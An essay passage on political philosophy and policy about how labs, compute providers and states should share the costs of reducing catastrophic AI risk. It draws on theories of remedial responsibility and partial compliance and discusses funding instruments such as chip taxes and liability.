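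A state's vote should not depend on how much it pays. Exposure to a serious risk gives people a claim to be heard, whether or not they contribute money. In the Montreal Protocol's fund, for example, richer countries provide the money, but developing countries hold half of the fourteen seats on the executive committee. The same rule would suit a fund for AI safety research better than urgent decisions, such as whether to halt a training run, because waiting for a majority of both richer and developing countries could be dangerous.

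In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue open to all governments. These give poor states better information and a place to object, but neither can impose requirements on a lab or its host government, and the panel does not cover military AI. The following month, the United States told the Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI. A country such as Malawi can now question the American government about a dangerous model in front of other states, but it still has no vote on whether a lab may train that model.

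## Combining the three grounds

A lab may have done the most to create a danger, a compute provider may have made the most money from it, and a state may have the most power to reduce it. Anyone who accepts all three grounds needs a way to decide what each party owes overall.

An invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose that a year's work on reducing catastrophic AI risk costs 100, in whatever unit one likes, and that one lab, one compute provider and one state have to cover it. Each ground taken alone splits the bill differently:

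| Ground | Lab | Compute provider | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Capacity | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Benefit | 25 | 55 | 20 |

None of these numbers is an estimate.

### Miller: weighing the links

David Miller's connection theory lists six links that can give an agent a remedial duty towards people in need:

- Causal responsibility: something the agent did helped to bring the situation about, perhaps by accident.
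- Outcome responsibility: the situation results from the agent's own choices, so it is fair to expect the agent to bear the cost, even if the choices were innocent. A restaurant that cooks so well that its neighbour loses customers has this kind of responsibility for the neighbour's losses.
- Moral responsibility: the agent is to blame.
- Benefit: the agent gained from what happened.
- Capacity: the agent is able to help.
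- Community: the agent and the people in need belong together, as members of a family or a nation do.

Causal, outcome and moral responsibility are all versions of contribution. Community is a further link between people who can help and people who need it. In Miller's example, anyone near a missing child has a reason to join the search, but the child's parents have an additional reason. He thinks sharing a nationality also gives people an additional reason to help one another. Community ties do little to divide the cost of preventing human extinction, because every state has residents to protect.

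No link automatically outranks the others. In *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Brooks quotes Miller as writing that "there is no algorithm" for settling conflicts between links, and that we have to rely on our intuitions about how much each one matters.

The simplest way to turn such intuitions into a bill is to take a weighted average of the shares that each ground assigns. With equal weights, the lab pays about 32, the compute provider 37 and the state 32. If contribution counts twice as much as each of the other two grounds, they pay about 39, 34 and 27. The lab replaces the compute provider as the largest payer once contribution has more than about 1.43 times the weight of each other ground.

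Doubling the weight on capacity instead makes the state pay most, at about 39, and doubling the weight on benefit raises the compute provider's share to about 41. A modest change in the weights can therefore make any of the three the largest payer. Each party is likely to find the weights that favor it intuitive, so a lab, for example, will tend to favor capacity.

Across those four sets of weights, the lab pays at least 26.25, the compute provider at least 33.75 and the state at least 27.5. These minimums add up to 87.5, so the parties disagree only about the remaining 12.5. Even if each party accepted only the ground that gave it the smallest share, the lab would pay 10, the compute provider 25 and the state 15, which would cover half the bill. The parties should therefore start paying before they settle the weights.

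Iwaki, who builds on Miller's theory, suggests another way to handle the uncertainty. People might agree that causing a problem and benefiting from it strengthen a duty, but divide the work by capacity, because it is nearly impossible to work out how much each person contributed to something as complicated as the world economy. In the example, the lab would then owe 10, despite having caused 60% of the risk. That seems too generous when there are only a few labs and one can at least roughly compare what they have done. Iwaki's proposal that the people affected should settle the division together in a cross-border democratic forum is more useful here, because the parties who have to pay should not choose the weights.

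### Brooks's objections to Miller

Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory can excuse a state that caused the suffering and was to blame for it. He also points out that no international mechanism makes the responsible state help or holds the guilty state to account.

The worry about letting culprits avoid responsibility is serious if the theory has to pick a single agent. A reckless lab could then point to a government with far more money and lawyers, and leave it to deal with the danger. The worry is less serious when several parties share the cost, because a lab that caused most of the risk will always pay something if contribution has any weight. In an emergency, a bystander can act first and recover the cost later, but that requires a court or a treaty, so Brooks is still right that the mechanism is missing.

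In his later article, Brooks also objects that Miller considers only nations as possible bearers of remedial duties. Miller thinks nationality matters because the relationship is valuable in itself, special duties are part of it, and honouring those duties need not deprive outsiders of what they are owed. Brooks replies that membership of the Catholic Church can meet the same conditions, and that a shared profession might too.

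A list of duty-bearers for AI needs to include companies as well as nations. Shared identity is an odd reason to include them, since Nvidia's shareholders, for example, have little in common beyond owning shares. A better reason is Collins's test of whether a body has its own procedure for making decisions. Brooks's suggestion about professions fits the people who build AI better. Engineers who move between labs and judge one another's work might have duties as members of a profession, such as reporting a dangerous shortcut, whatever duties their employer has.

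### Caney: those who caused it pay first

Caney ranks the grounds instead of weighting them. Those who caused the problem pay first, and those able to pay cover only what is left.

If the lab, the compute provider and the state caused the whole risk and can all afford their shares, they pay 60, 25 and 15 percent of the cost, respectively. These shares cover the full cost, so the state's wealth and the compute provider's profits don't affect the split.

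The result changes if part of the danger would exist without AI. Suppose 20 of the 100 pays for defences against pandemics that terrorists could cause anyway. Dividing the other 80 by contribution gives the lab 48, the compute provider 20 and the state 12. Dividing the 20 by capacity adds 2, 6 and 12, so the lab pays 50 in total, the compute provider 26 and the state 24. The lab would like as much of the danger as possible to count as danger that would exist without AI, since every 10 it can move into that category saves it 5. Ranking the grounds therefore doesn't end the haggling, but it usefully turns some of it into an argument about facts.

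Knight (2011), in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, agrees with Caney that several values matter but has three objections to how Caney combines them.

One objection to "polluter pays" is that it treats necessities and luxuries alike. A family heating its home in a very cold country pays as much per kilo of carbon as someone who enjoys powerful cars. A lab could argue on the same grounds that it should be charged less for a model that designs vaccines than for an equally risky one that writes advertisements. The analogy is imperfect, because the family needs heating to live decently and no lab needs to train a frontier model for that reason. There may be a case for subsidising vaccine research, but a government can do that openly, without pretending that the model is less dangerous.

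Knight also objects that, under the exemption for the poor, someone just below a decent standard of living pays nothing for their pollution while someone just above it pays in full. A poor household could burn coal because it is very slightly cheaper than clean energy, and owe nothing for the harm to others, many of them equally poor. Caney replied in correspondence that people are entitled only to the emissions they need to be able to reach a decent standard of living, and are responsible for how they use them. Knight answers that the small saving on coal might be what makes a decent standard of living possible, and that there must still be some limit.

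Companies do not have a standard of living, so Caney's exemption does not cover them. But a law that exempted every developer below a certain revenue would have the same defect, because a start-up with few customers could release the weights of a dangerous model and owe nothing. Any exemption should therefore depend on how risky the model is.

Knight imagines a tyrant who lives on stolen Nazi gold and has spent some of it on wind turbines. Under "polluter pays", he owes less than a saintly person who pollutes slightly more, even if the gold belonged to the saint's family. Knight thinks Caney's approach is inconsistent, because it considers only pollution at first but every kind of injustice when dividing what is left over. Caney could remove the inconsistency by ignoring unrelated injustices at both stages rather than counting them at both. This seems better for AI, since other laws can deal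 with a lab that mistreats its staff.

Knight proposes judging a distribution by how much it raises people's overall level of advantage, how much it helps the worst off, and how far it rewards people for making better choices. This removes the sharp threshold, but it doesn't specify weights either. It is also hard to apply to a lab, a chip maker and a state, because one would first have to trace each payment to the shareholders, customers and taxpayers who bear it.

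### Page: a separate job for each ground

Page (2008), in *Distributing the burdens of climate change*, criticised an earlier version of Caney's view for not weighting or ranking the three grounds. Page instead uses each ground for a different purpose. Ability to pay determines who has to pay, benefit sets their initial shares, and contribution adjusts those shares.

In the example, all three parties can afford to pay, so the first division is 25 for the lab, 55 for the compute provider and 20 for the state. Page gives no formula for the adjustment. If we move each share halfway towards the contribution figure, the lab pays 42.5, the compute provider 40 and the state 17.5. The state pays far less than with equal weights, because its capacity affects only whether it pays, not how much. That will appeal to people who think a rich bystander should help modestly, but anyone who thinks the duty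 grows with wealth will reject it.

The methods compare as follows, with shares rounded to the nearest whole number in some rows:

| Method | Lab | Compute provider | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 32 | 37 | 32 |
| Contribution counts double | 39 | 34 | 27 |
| Capacity counts double | 26 | 35 | 39 |
| Benefit counts double | 30 | 41 | 29 |
| Caney, if the three caused all the risk | 60 | 25 | 15 |
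| Caney, if 20 of the 100 has another cause | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| Page, adjusting halfway | 42.5 | 40 | 17.5 |

Page is suspicious of weights that nobody defends. In 2007 the charity Oxfam published an index for dividing the cost of adapting to climate change, and gave contribution and capacity equal weight without justifying the choice. A rival scheme, Greenhouse Development Rights, gave capacity 60% and contribution 40%. Page prefers this scheme overall, but finds its split poorly explained too.

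The two indexes also show that the choice of weights sometimes matters little. Oxfam put the United States at 51.4% on contribution and 36.0% on capacity, which averages about 44%. Applying the rival scheme's weights to Oxfam's figures gives about 42%. But the rival scheme measured contribution and capacity differently, and it gave the United States 34.3%. Most of the gap between 44% and 34.3% came from decisions about what to count and which countries to exempt. Oxfam, for example, exempted every country that scored below 0.9 on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Portugal scored 0.904 in 2004 and 0.897 in 2005, so it would owe a share based on its 2004 score but be exempt based on its 2005 score.

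Weights matter more in the invented example because its three grounds give such different results. Even there, the choice of measure could matter as much, because measuring contribution by computing power instead of estimated risk might change the figure of 60 by more than the outcome of any dispute over weights would change the final bill.

### Young: responsibility without blame

Iris Marion Young started from injustices that many people produce together while following rules that nearly everyone accepts. Her main example was the sweatshop. A factory owner keeps wages low because clothing brands demand low prices and quick delivery, and the brands demand these because shoppers want cheap clothes and shareholders want profits. Young thought it was usually impossible to trace the harm to any one of them.

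She used the term "liability model" for the usual approach of looking for agents whose voluntary acts caused the harm. In her alternative, the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame. Each of them can decide what to do by considering how much power they have over the process, how much it privileges them, how much interest they have in changing it, and how well they can act together with others.

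The competition that makes labs and governments hurry looks a lot like this. Labs and the American and Chinese governments have the most power over that competition, and chip makers and early investors are among the most privileged by it. Everyone has an interest in avoiding extinction, so interest doesn't distinguish the parties much.

The labs' ability to act together also matters, because a lab that can achieve little by slowing down alone may achieve a great deal by slowing down with four others. Measuring each lab's capacity separately therefore understates what the labs can do. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, which on Young's view gives them more responsibility than they had before.

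Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, think that Young gave up on liability too quickly. They make several criticisms of her model:

- It wipes the slate clean. Because Young looks forward and not back, an agent that could have helped cheaply and did nothing owes no more afterwards than it did before. A lab that ignored the danger for ten years would begin the eleventh with no extra duty.
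- It is vague. Young leaves it to each agent to decide what it is reasonable to do.
- Power and privilege are as hard to measure as causation. Poorer shoppers may gain most from sweatshops, because they buy the cheapest clothes, but richer shoppers can change their habits more easily, and it is unclear which group Young should call more privileged.
- Nobody can enforce a duty that nobody has specified. Young relies on people calling one another to account in public, without explaining what would make powerful companies listen.

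For AI, the clean slate is probably the worst of these problems, since it would reward delay. A supporter of Young could fix this by letting past failures increase present duties, but Barry and Macdonald note that this would bring the view much closer to the liability model.

They also argue that liability can handle complicated causes, including overdetermination, and that blaming one party need not excuse the rest. Campaigns against Nike, for example, seem to have made ordinary shoppers feel more involved. When clothing companies said they had no control over their subcontractors, campaigners answered that they should set up systems to monitor them. Likewise, a chip maker that says it does not know where its chips end up should set up systems to track them.

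The legal theorist Gunther Teubner, whom Barry and Macdonald discuss, would go further and give every member of a business network a duty to coordinate with the others. This keeps much of the appeal of Young's model, but unlike in her model, a court could check whether a member had met its duty. A lab would breach the duty if it refused even to discuss a joint slowdown, but not if it tried to coordinate one and failed.

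None of this determines how to divide the bill of 100. Young did not want a formula, and she may have been right that people need some discretion over how they help. But a finance ministry has to charge a specific amount, not "what is reasonable", so her model is more useful for deciding what labs and governments should do together than for deciding who pays.

### Dividing the tasks

Part of the conflict between the grounds comes from treating risk reduction as a single responsibility. It includes at least paying, doing the research and enforcing the rules, and the grounds do not apply equally to all three.

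Who should do the research depends largely on capacity, and the state should handle enforcement for the same reason, however much the lab contributed to the risk or the compute provider earned. Causing most of the risk, for example, would not qualify a reckless lab to police its competitors.

Separating the tasks also corrects the capacity figures. The state's 60 in the example reflects its legal power as well as its money. Once the state has taken on enforcement, only money should count when dividing the bill. Suppose that, based on ability to pay alone, the lab's share is 15, the compute provider's 45 and the state's 40. If the three grounds are weighted equally, their shares of the bill are then about 33, 42 and 25.

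Dividing the tasks settles who should inspect and who should experiment, but not who should pay. If contribution counts double, the shares become 40, 37.5 and 22.5 percent, and the lab's share again exceeds the compute provider's. Two people who disagree about whether causing a danger matters more than profiting from it will therefore still disagree about which company should pay the most.

It also raises a new question about when work that a party does itself should count towards its share. Suppose 10 of the 100 pays for research that only the lab can carry out, and the lab owes 39. It seems fair for the lab to do the research and pay the other 29 in cash. But ordinary testing of its own new model should not count towards the 39, because the lab has to do that anyway to avoid imposing a risk carelessly. Otherwise, a lab could relabel its existing safety budget as its contribution and pay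 almost nothing new.

Skilled people are harder to share out than money. The same few hundred researchers might be able to study models at a lab or inspect them for a government, and both employers could make good use of them. We can't choose between the employers on capacity, because either could do its job if it had the staff. The choice has to depend on where a researcher would reduce the risk most.

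### What 272 experts thought

AI experts' intuitions are available as well as philosophers'. Saeri and colleagues (2026) asked AI experts who is responsible for dealing with each risk, and the experts rated AI developers and governments highest. This was a Delphi study, an anonymous survey that runs over several rounds. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed any one risk.

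The low overall rating for infrastructure providers is weak evidence that chip makers owe little. The survey grouped suppliers of computing power with suppliers of data, and some experts commented that the two have different responsibilities. The ratings also varied by risk, averaging 4.8 for environmental harm and 3.8 for weapons and cyberattacks. Weapons and cyberattacks matter far more for catastrophe than most of the risks that lowered the overall rating.

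Each rating merged obligation, capability and causal influence, so the ratings hide the disagreement that a theory of combined grounds has to resolve. Suppose a bankrupt lab caused a danger it can no longer do anything about, and a rich chip maker that did not cause the danger could easily remove it. An expert might reasonably give both a 3. The contribution principle would place the burden on the lab and the capacity principle would place it on the chip maker, but nobody could tell from the ratings which principle the expert held.

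The written comments suggest that experts had different grounds in mind. One rated developers as primarily responsible because they decide how to design a model. Another thought governments had even more responsibility than companies because protecting the public is their job. Both comments support a high rating, but only the one about developers gives a reason to make someone pay for causing the risk.

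Because the definition of responsibility includes obligation, it would be circular to argue that labs ought to lead because experts rate them as highly responsible. The rating already includes the opinion that labs ought to lead. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive. A better survey would ask about these one at a time.

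Even that survey would not settle the moral question. AI experts know more than most people about which actors cause a risk and which could reduce it, and their answers on those points deserve a lot of weight. But knowing how language models work gives no special insight into whether causing a risk matters more than being able to reduce it. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as "largely normative" and think that more data would not resolve it. The panel was also unrepresentative of the people the answer would affect. Of the 211 experts whose region the survey lists, two were from Africa. A more representative panel would have more authority to choose the weights, as Iwaki's forum might, but its members would still have to give reasons for their choice.

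Companies do not seem to be guided by the experts' view, since the companion study by Saeri and colleagues found no apparent link between companies' rated responsibility for a risk and their public acknowledgement of it. But among the 100 largest companies, each extra point that experts gave a sector for vulnerability to a risk was associated with a rise of about 7.4 percentage points in the chance that a company acknowledged that risk. The most likely explanation is that companies write about what could hurt them, which is what investors want to know from an annual report. None of the 100 mentioned the danger of developers racing one another at the expense of safety, though experts ranked it among the most severe.

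Of the same 100 companies, 71 described measures against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure was for. Even if an outsider settled the right weights and worked out that a company owed a 37% share, they would still struggle to tell how much of that share the company was already providing.

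## When some parties do not do their share

Every way of dividing the bill of 100 assumes that all three parties pay. If the three grounds count equally, and only money counts as capacity, the lab owes about 33, the compute provider 42 and the state 25. If the compute provider refuses to pay, the lab and the state together contribute 58, leaving a shortfall of 42.

In *Taking up the slack*, Miller (2013) considers cases where many agents could avert a harm by acting together and each knows its fair share, but some choose not to do theirs. One of his examples is an agreement on fishing quotas that would protect the stock if every country kept to it. If some countries overfish, the others have to decide whether to catch less than their quotas allow.

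### Doing one's fair share and no more

Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, proposed that a principle of beneficence should not require more of people when they expect others to do less. He called this the Compliance Condition. In his view, people should do as much good as they can, but only up to what would be required of them if everyone complied.

According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory*, Liam Murphy thinks the duty to rescue belongs to the whole group of people who could help, and each member owes only a fair part of it. He contrasts this with the duty not to harm, which each person has individually. So even if Murphy is right, a lab could use his argument to refuse to pay for what a compute provider left undone, but not to excuse its own careless training.

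David Miller reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. People who fail to do their share are moral agents, unlike a fallen tree that blocks a rescuer's path. They therefore remain responsible for the failure, and Miller thinks it would be wrong to pass their share to those who have done their own.

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, tests the view that nobody ever owes more than a fair share. Two adults are beside a pond in which two children are drowning. Each adult could easily save one child, but one of them does nothing. The other could save both, though only just. On this view, the second adult may save one child and walk away, which hardly anyone would accept. *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) points out that people in desperate need, like those asked to do more, should not have to suffer for other people's failings, and that they have far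 more to lose.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska add that the remaining adult's duty seems the same whether the others walked off or a fallen tree kept them from the water. Likewise, if an earthquake had destroyed the compute provider's factories, few people would let the lab and the state stop at 58, and the public needs the other 42 just as much when the provider refuses.

They also object that Murphy has to fix everyone's share at a particular moment, and any moment is arbitrary if people keep arriving at the pond. New AI companies keep arriving too. The shares also can't really be fixed. If one of ten adults quickly saves all ten children, the other nine have nothing left to do. Their duties shrank because of what somebody else did, so it is hard to see why duties could never grow for the same reason.

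*The limits of nonideal duties* defends Murphy against three common objections and argues that fair shares may require at least as much for people in need as a duty to cover for defaulters would. If so, the two sides may disagree more about why parties should act than about how much they should do.

Neither Murphy nor Miller says that the second adult may leave a child to drown. Miller thinks she has a humanitarian obligation to save both children, though not a duty of justice. Murphy allows that his principle may not cover some special emergencies, but he would apply it to recurring ones. A lab could argue that AI safety is a yearly expense, so it resembles world poverty more than a child in a pond. But a natural reason for treating recurring emergencies differently is that responding to them could take over a person's life, and a somewhat larger safety budget would not do that to a rich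 company.

### How much more the lab and the state owe

The philosopher Anja Karnein argues that people can have a duty to cover for defaulters even though this is unfair to the people who step in. Finley agrees that the unfairness does not weaken the duty to help and should count against the defaulter, for instance when deciding what compensation it owes. On his account, the idle adult wrongs both the child he was supposed to save and the adult who had to do his work, and he still wrongs that adult if both children survive.

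The lab and the state could divide the missing 42 in several ways:

| How they cover the 42 | Lab pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|
| They do not cover it | 33 | 25 |
| In proportion to their original shares | 57 | 43 |
| In proportion to what they can afford | 45 | 55 |

The last row uses the earlier figures for ability to pay, 15 for the lab and 40 for the state. This split seems the fairest, because the reason to cover a shortfall is that people are still in danger and somebody can help. The lab has already paid for its own part in causing the danger, and the compute provider's refusal does not increase that part. If the lab had encouraged the refusal, there would be a case for charging the lab more.

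The duty has limits. Finley says that a rescuer must save as many people as she can, given her abilities, how many need help, what others can be expected to do and how much she can reasonably be asked to sacrifice. In another of his cases, three children are drowning. One adult could easily save two of them but saves none, and the other saves two through tremendous exertion. The third child drowns, and only the idle adult has wronged her. By the same reasoning, a state that covered as much of the shortfall as it reasonably could would not wrong the people it left exposed. Finley also mentions Keith Horton's view that the objection to covering for others gets stronger as the amount grows. That seems right for a lab asked to pay the compute provider's share, then a second lab's and finally the state's.

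The lab and the state should be able to recover the money later. The compute provider still owes its 42, of which about 11 should go to the lab and 30 to the state, with interest. The state can collect through taxes, but the lab would need a law giving it a claim. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests a similar approach to compensation after a disaster, with other firms' payments treated as loans that the responsible firm must repay.

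Asking the lab to advance the money is much less unfair if it is likely to be repaid. The prospect of repayment also helps with a worry that Finley attributes to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen: if everyone knows that conscientious people will make up a shortfall, others will be more tempted to default. Finley replies that the defaulters would still be acting wrongly, but admits that he has no answer if Cohen's point is about psychology. Interest and a penalty would answer the worry better, because the compute provider would then lose money by waiting for others to pay.

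### When part of a remedy is worthless

Some remedies work only when they are complete. Finley imagines a poisoned man who needs an antidote made of two ingredients, each useless without the other. Jones has one and Smith has the other, but Smith refuses to give his up because he likes its colour. Jones rushes over with hers and begs Smith to help, but the man dies. Finley holds Smith, but not Jones, responsible for the death. If neither had been willing to help, he would hold both responsible, even though neither could have saved the man alone.

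A rule that each party must do its fair share and no more works badly here. Jones's share is her ingredient, and handing it over achieves nothing without Smith's. If she can buy Smith's ingredient at a reasonable price, she ought to, since otherwise the man will die. If she can't, she should show that she is willing to do her part, and she should try to change Smith's mind.

Most of the spending in the invented bill would do some good even if the full amount were never raised. Research and testing can each reduce the risk somewhat, so raising 58 of the 100 is better than raising nothing. But suppose that 50 of the 100 is for an inspection system that works only if it covers every lab, and the parties can fund only half of it. They should then either raise the rest or spend what they have on something else, and either choice changes what each party originally had to do.

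A lab's decision to hold back can also achieve nothing by itself. In the earlier example, two labs' models would each create the same 10% risk, so the whole risk remains if only one lab holds back. Each lab's restraint is then like one ingredient of the antidote, and each owes the other a serious offer to hold back together.

### Making others comply

The discussion so far has mostly treated the shortfall as a burden to divide. In *Two Kinds of Climate Justice*, Caney (2014) calls this approach burden-sharing justice, because it starts from how to divide the work fairly among those with duties. His alternative, harm avoidance, starts from the disaster that must be prevented and then works out who must do what to prevent it.

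Harm avoidance gives some agents what Caney, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, calls second-order responsibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* explains that a first-order responsibility is to cut emissions, help people adapt or bear the cost, while a second-order responsibility is to make sure that others do so. For AI, paying for safety research would be a first-order responsibility, and passing a law that makes compute providers pay for it would be a second-order one.

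Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, lists six possible responses when some parties default. Each has a counterpart for AI:

| Caney's response | Possible example for AI |
|---|---|
| Accept a less ambitious target | Tolerate a higher chance of catastrophe |
| Have others do more | The lab and the state cover the 42 |
| Let measures burden third parties | Monitor cloud customers more closely than privacy would normally allow |
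| Let victims impose burdens on defaulters | Exposed countries ban a careless lab's products |
| Compromise other moral ideals | Build power stations for safety research in places of great natural value |
| Change the incentives | Tax or fine those who do not contribute |

The last response seems best when there is time for it. It puts the burden back on the party that defaulted, so even Murphy and Miller have little reason to object. Lowering the target puts the burden on the people in danger, who should be the last to bear it.

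Second-order duties fall mainly on those with power over the party that has defaulted, because nobody else can carry them out. Caney argues that if two people can influence whether a university sells its shares in fossil fuel companies, the one with more power has the greater responsibility to act. He also expects more from agents who have more than they are entitled to. In the invented case, the state can tax the compute provider. The lab depends on the provider for chips and can do little except argue and perhaps buy elsewhere. If a lab had defaulted instead, the compute provider would have had considerable power over it, because it could refuse to supply more chips.

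So the party with the strongest second-order duty need not have caused the danger or profited from it. It doesn't have to be rich either, since passing a tax costs a government far less than paying the 42 itself.

The arrangement is weakest when the state does not do its share, because nobody can tax a government, though voters, courts and other governments have some influence over it. Caney suggests that campaigners use the regular reviews under the Paris Agreement to rank governments by how well they keep their climate promises. Campaigners could track compliance with the White House accord in a similar way, starting with which companies meet its 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. This would put some pressure on the government as well as the companies, because the president signed the accord.

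The duty also has a negative version, which is easier to fulfil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a duty not to thwart others' efforts, citing fossil fuel companies that worked hard to undermine climate policy. A lab that paid its full 33 while lobbying to keep the compute provider untaxed would breach this duty.

### Whether paying more could raise the risk

A careful lab may object that covering for others would make the world more dangerous. As Friedman explains, a firm that moves computing power and money from capabilities to safety may lose ground to rivals that do not. He quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised they were coming anyway and he could "either be a spectator or a participant".

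The argument could be right in the earlier example of two labs, where the careful lab's model carries a 4% risk and the careless lab's model carries 10%. Suppose that whichever lab finishes first keeps the other out of the market. If the careful lab has a 70% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 5.8%. Now suppose it moves more of its researchers and chips to safety, which lowers its model's risk to 3% but also lowers its chance of finishing first to 50%. The overall risk rises to 6.5%. The extra safety work would have lowered the overall risk only if the lab had kept more than a 60% chance of finishing first.

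The expert panel in Saeri and colleagues' study gave this kind of competition the highest average severity of the 24 risks, tied with dangerous capabilities. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from it within five years at 16.6%, using the study's broad definition of catastrophe.

Every lab could use the argument to excuse itself. Each can describe itself as careful and its rivals as careless, and if they all act on this, nobody covers the shortfall. The argument depends on a rival being more dangerous, so it can't be true of the most dangerous lab, but that lab will probably make it too.

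Finley discusses a similar excuse. Six children are drowning, and three adults could each save two easily and three at most. One adult saves three, and the others do nothing. Each idle adult can point out that if he alone had helped, the first adult would still have had to save three. Finley holds both responsible, because neither was willing to help and their failures together created the extra burden. Two labs that each skimp on safety because of the other are in much the same position.

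The objection also applies in fewer cases than it seems to, because it depends on the size of the total bill. If the bill were $1 billion a year, the lab's extra share of about 11% would come to about $114 million. For Anthropic, that would be less than 0.3% of its recent annual rate of spending on computing power, hardly enough to decide who finishes first. If the bill were Jones's $310 billion, the extra would be about $35 billion, and the objection would be serious.

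What the money buys also matters. Friedman notes that one company's use of a tool for controlling AI does not leave less of it for others, and that rivals can easily copy such tools once they are released. This makes the tools hard to profit from, but it also means they could make the careless lab's model safer. A lab does not fall behind by supporting a rule that binds its rivals equally, so the argument does not excuse it from that second-order duty.

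### Offers that depend on others

If a lab really can't slow down alone, it can offer to slow down with others. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its co-founder, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported that the two men suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

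Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought that a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A lab could then stay within the limit while its models became more capable in other ways.

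Both responses are in effect conditional offers, since shared limits need other labs to take part. Caney endorses Holly Lawford-Smith's view that everyone has a duty to signal a willingness to cooperate, and the proposals partly fulfil that duty. Whether an offer fulfils the rest of a lab's duty depends on what the lab could achieve alone. If one lab's restraint would leave the whole danger in place, as in the antidote case, a sincere offer and a real effort to persuade the others may be all we can ask of it. But an adult at the pond can't fulfil his duty by offering to save one child if the other adult saves the second, because he can save a child whatever she does. Similarly, a lab can test its models and pay its share without waiting for its competitors.

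Altman and Brockman also said that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control. Taken literally, this preference does not depend on what other labs do. But to turn it into a commitment, they would have to say what they would do if their rivals refused every limit.

An offer to slow down is also worth little if its terms make it nearly impossible to accept. A lab that would slow down only if every company in the world did so could wait forever, while one that would join an agreement among the four or five leading labs might soon have to keep its word. Kaplan's criticism of perplexity is a good reason to reject it as a measure, since a limit that labs can easily evade would not reduce the risk. Anthropic then has a duty to help find a better measure, and the offer to collaborate is a start. Publishing the figures was useful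 and did not depend on anyone else.

If a lab offers to accept a limit on the condition that its rivals do too, a government could meet much of that condition by imposing the limit on every lab in its territory. The lab would then have little ground for opposing the law, except that foreign labs would remain free to ignore it.

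## Levies, liability and funds that would carry out the duties

In the invented case, the state needs a tax or a liability rule to make the compute provider pay its 42. Economists and lawyers have proposed several such instruments, which have different justifications and raise money at different times.

| Instrument | Main ground | Who pays first | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI chips | Contribution | Chip makers | At once |
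| Tax on the use of models | Benefit | AI companies | At once |
| Strict liability | Contribution | The lab that caused the harm | After a disaster |
| Damages for near misses | Contribution | The lab that ran the risk | After a smaller accident |
| Shared residual liability | Contribution and capacity | The other labs | After a disaster |
| Insurance with a state backstop | Contribution, then capacity | Labs, then taxpayers | Premiums at once, the rest after a disaster |
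| Windfall Clause | Benefit | Companies with extreme profits | When the profits arrive |

Liability can prevent harm even though labs pay damages only afterwards, because the prospect of paying gives them a reason to be careful. It does much less to encourage research that would help every lab, because such research is a public good, as Weil points out in *The limits of liability* (2024). Liability is therefore mainly a way to make labs careful with their own models, and taxes are a better way to pay for shared research.

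### A tax on AI chips

Jones raised the idea of a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to fund safety research. He thought some intervention was needed because the labs' actions have huge effects on other people. No lab would fall behind by paying the tax, since its rivals would pay it too.

At the pace of its latest quarter, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data-centre products a year, so a 0.23% tax on those sales would raise the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley recommend for AI. Raising Jones's $310 billion would take a 72% tax even if sales stayed the same, and they would surely fall at that rate.

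The company that sends the tax to the government may not bear the cost. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can presumably charge about as much as buyers will pay, so much of the tax would come out of its profits, which would suit the benefit principle. Once factories can make enough chips to meet demand, Nvidia could pass more of the tax on to labs and cloud companies, which would pass some of it on to their customers.

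Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that a compute tax is about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance, such as total output. This is a good objection to taxing a weather forecaster, whose chips endanger nobody, but a weaker one to taxing a lab that endangers others, because total output doesn't account for that danger.

The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points to a conflict between raising money and slowing AI. A tax high enough to discourage training reduces its own revenue, which also falls as training becomes more efficient. A government that wants to fund research should therefore set a low rate and use other rules if it wants to slow the labs.

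The tax is also a poor measure of risk. For that reason, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) favours a tax for carbon but liability for AI. The government could refund the tax on chips that labs use for safety work, but it would then have to decide what counts as safety work. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) argues that tax policy could do much to make AI safer, but it also complains of "safety-washing", which a refund would reward.

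### Taxes on the use of models

AI companies bill many customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing the companies on these bills, for example at 10%. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens. If they could not verify it, they would apply a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine how the model produced its output. The revenue would go to the country where the customer lives, so Argentina could tax its residents' use of an American model.

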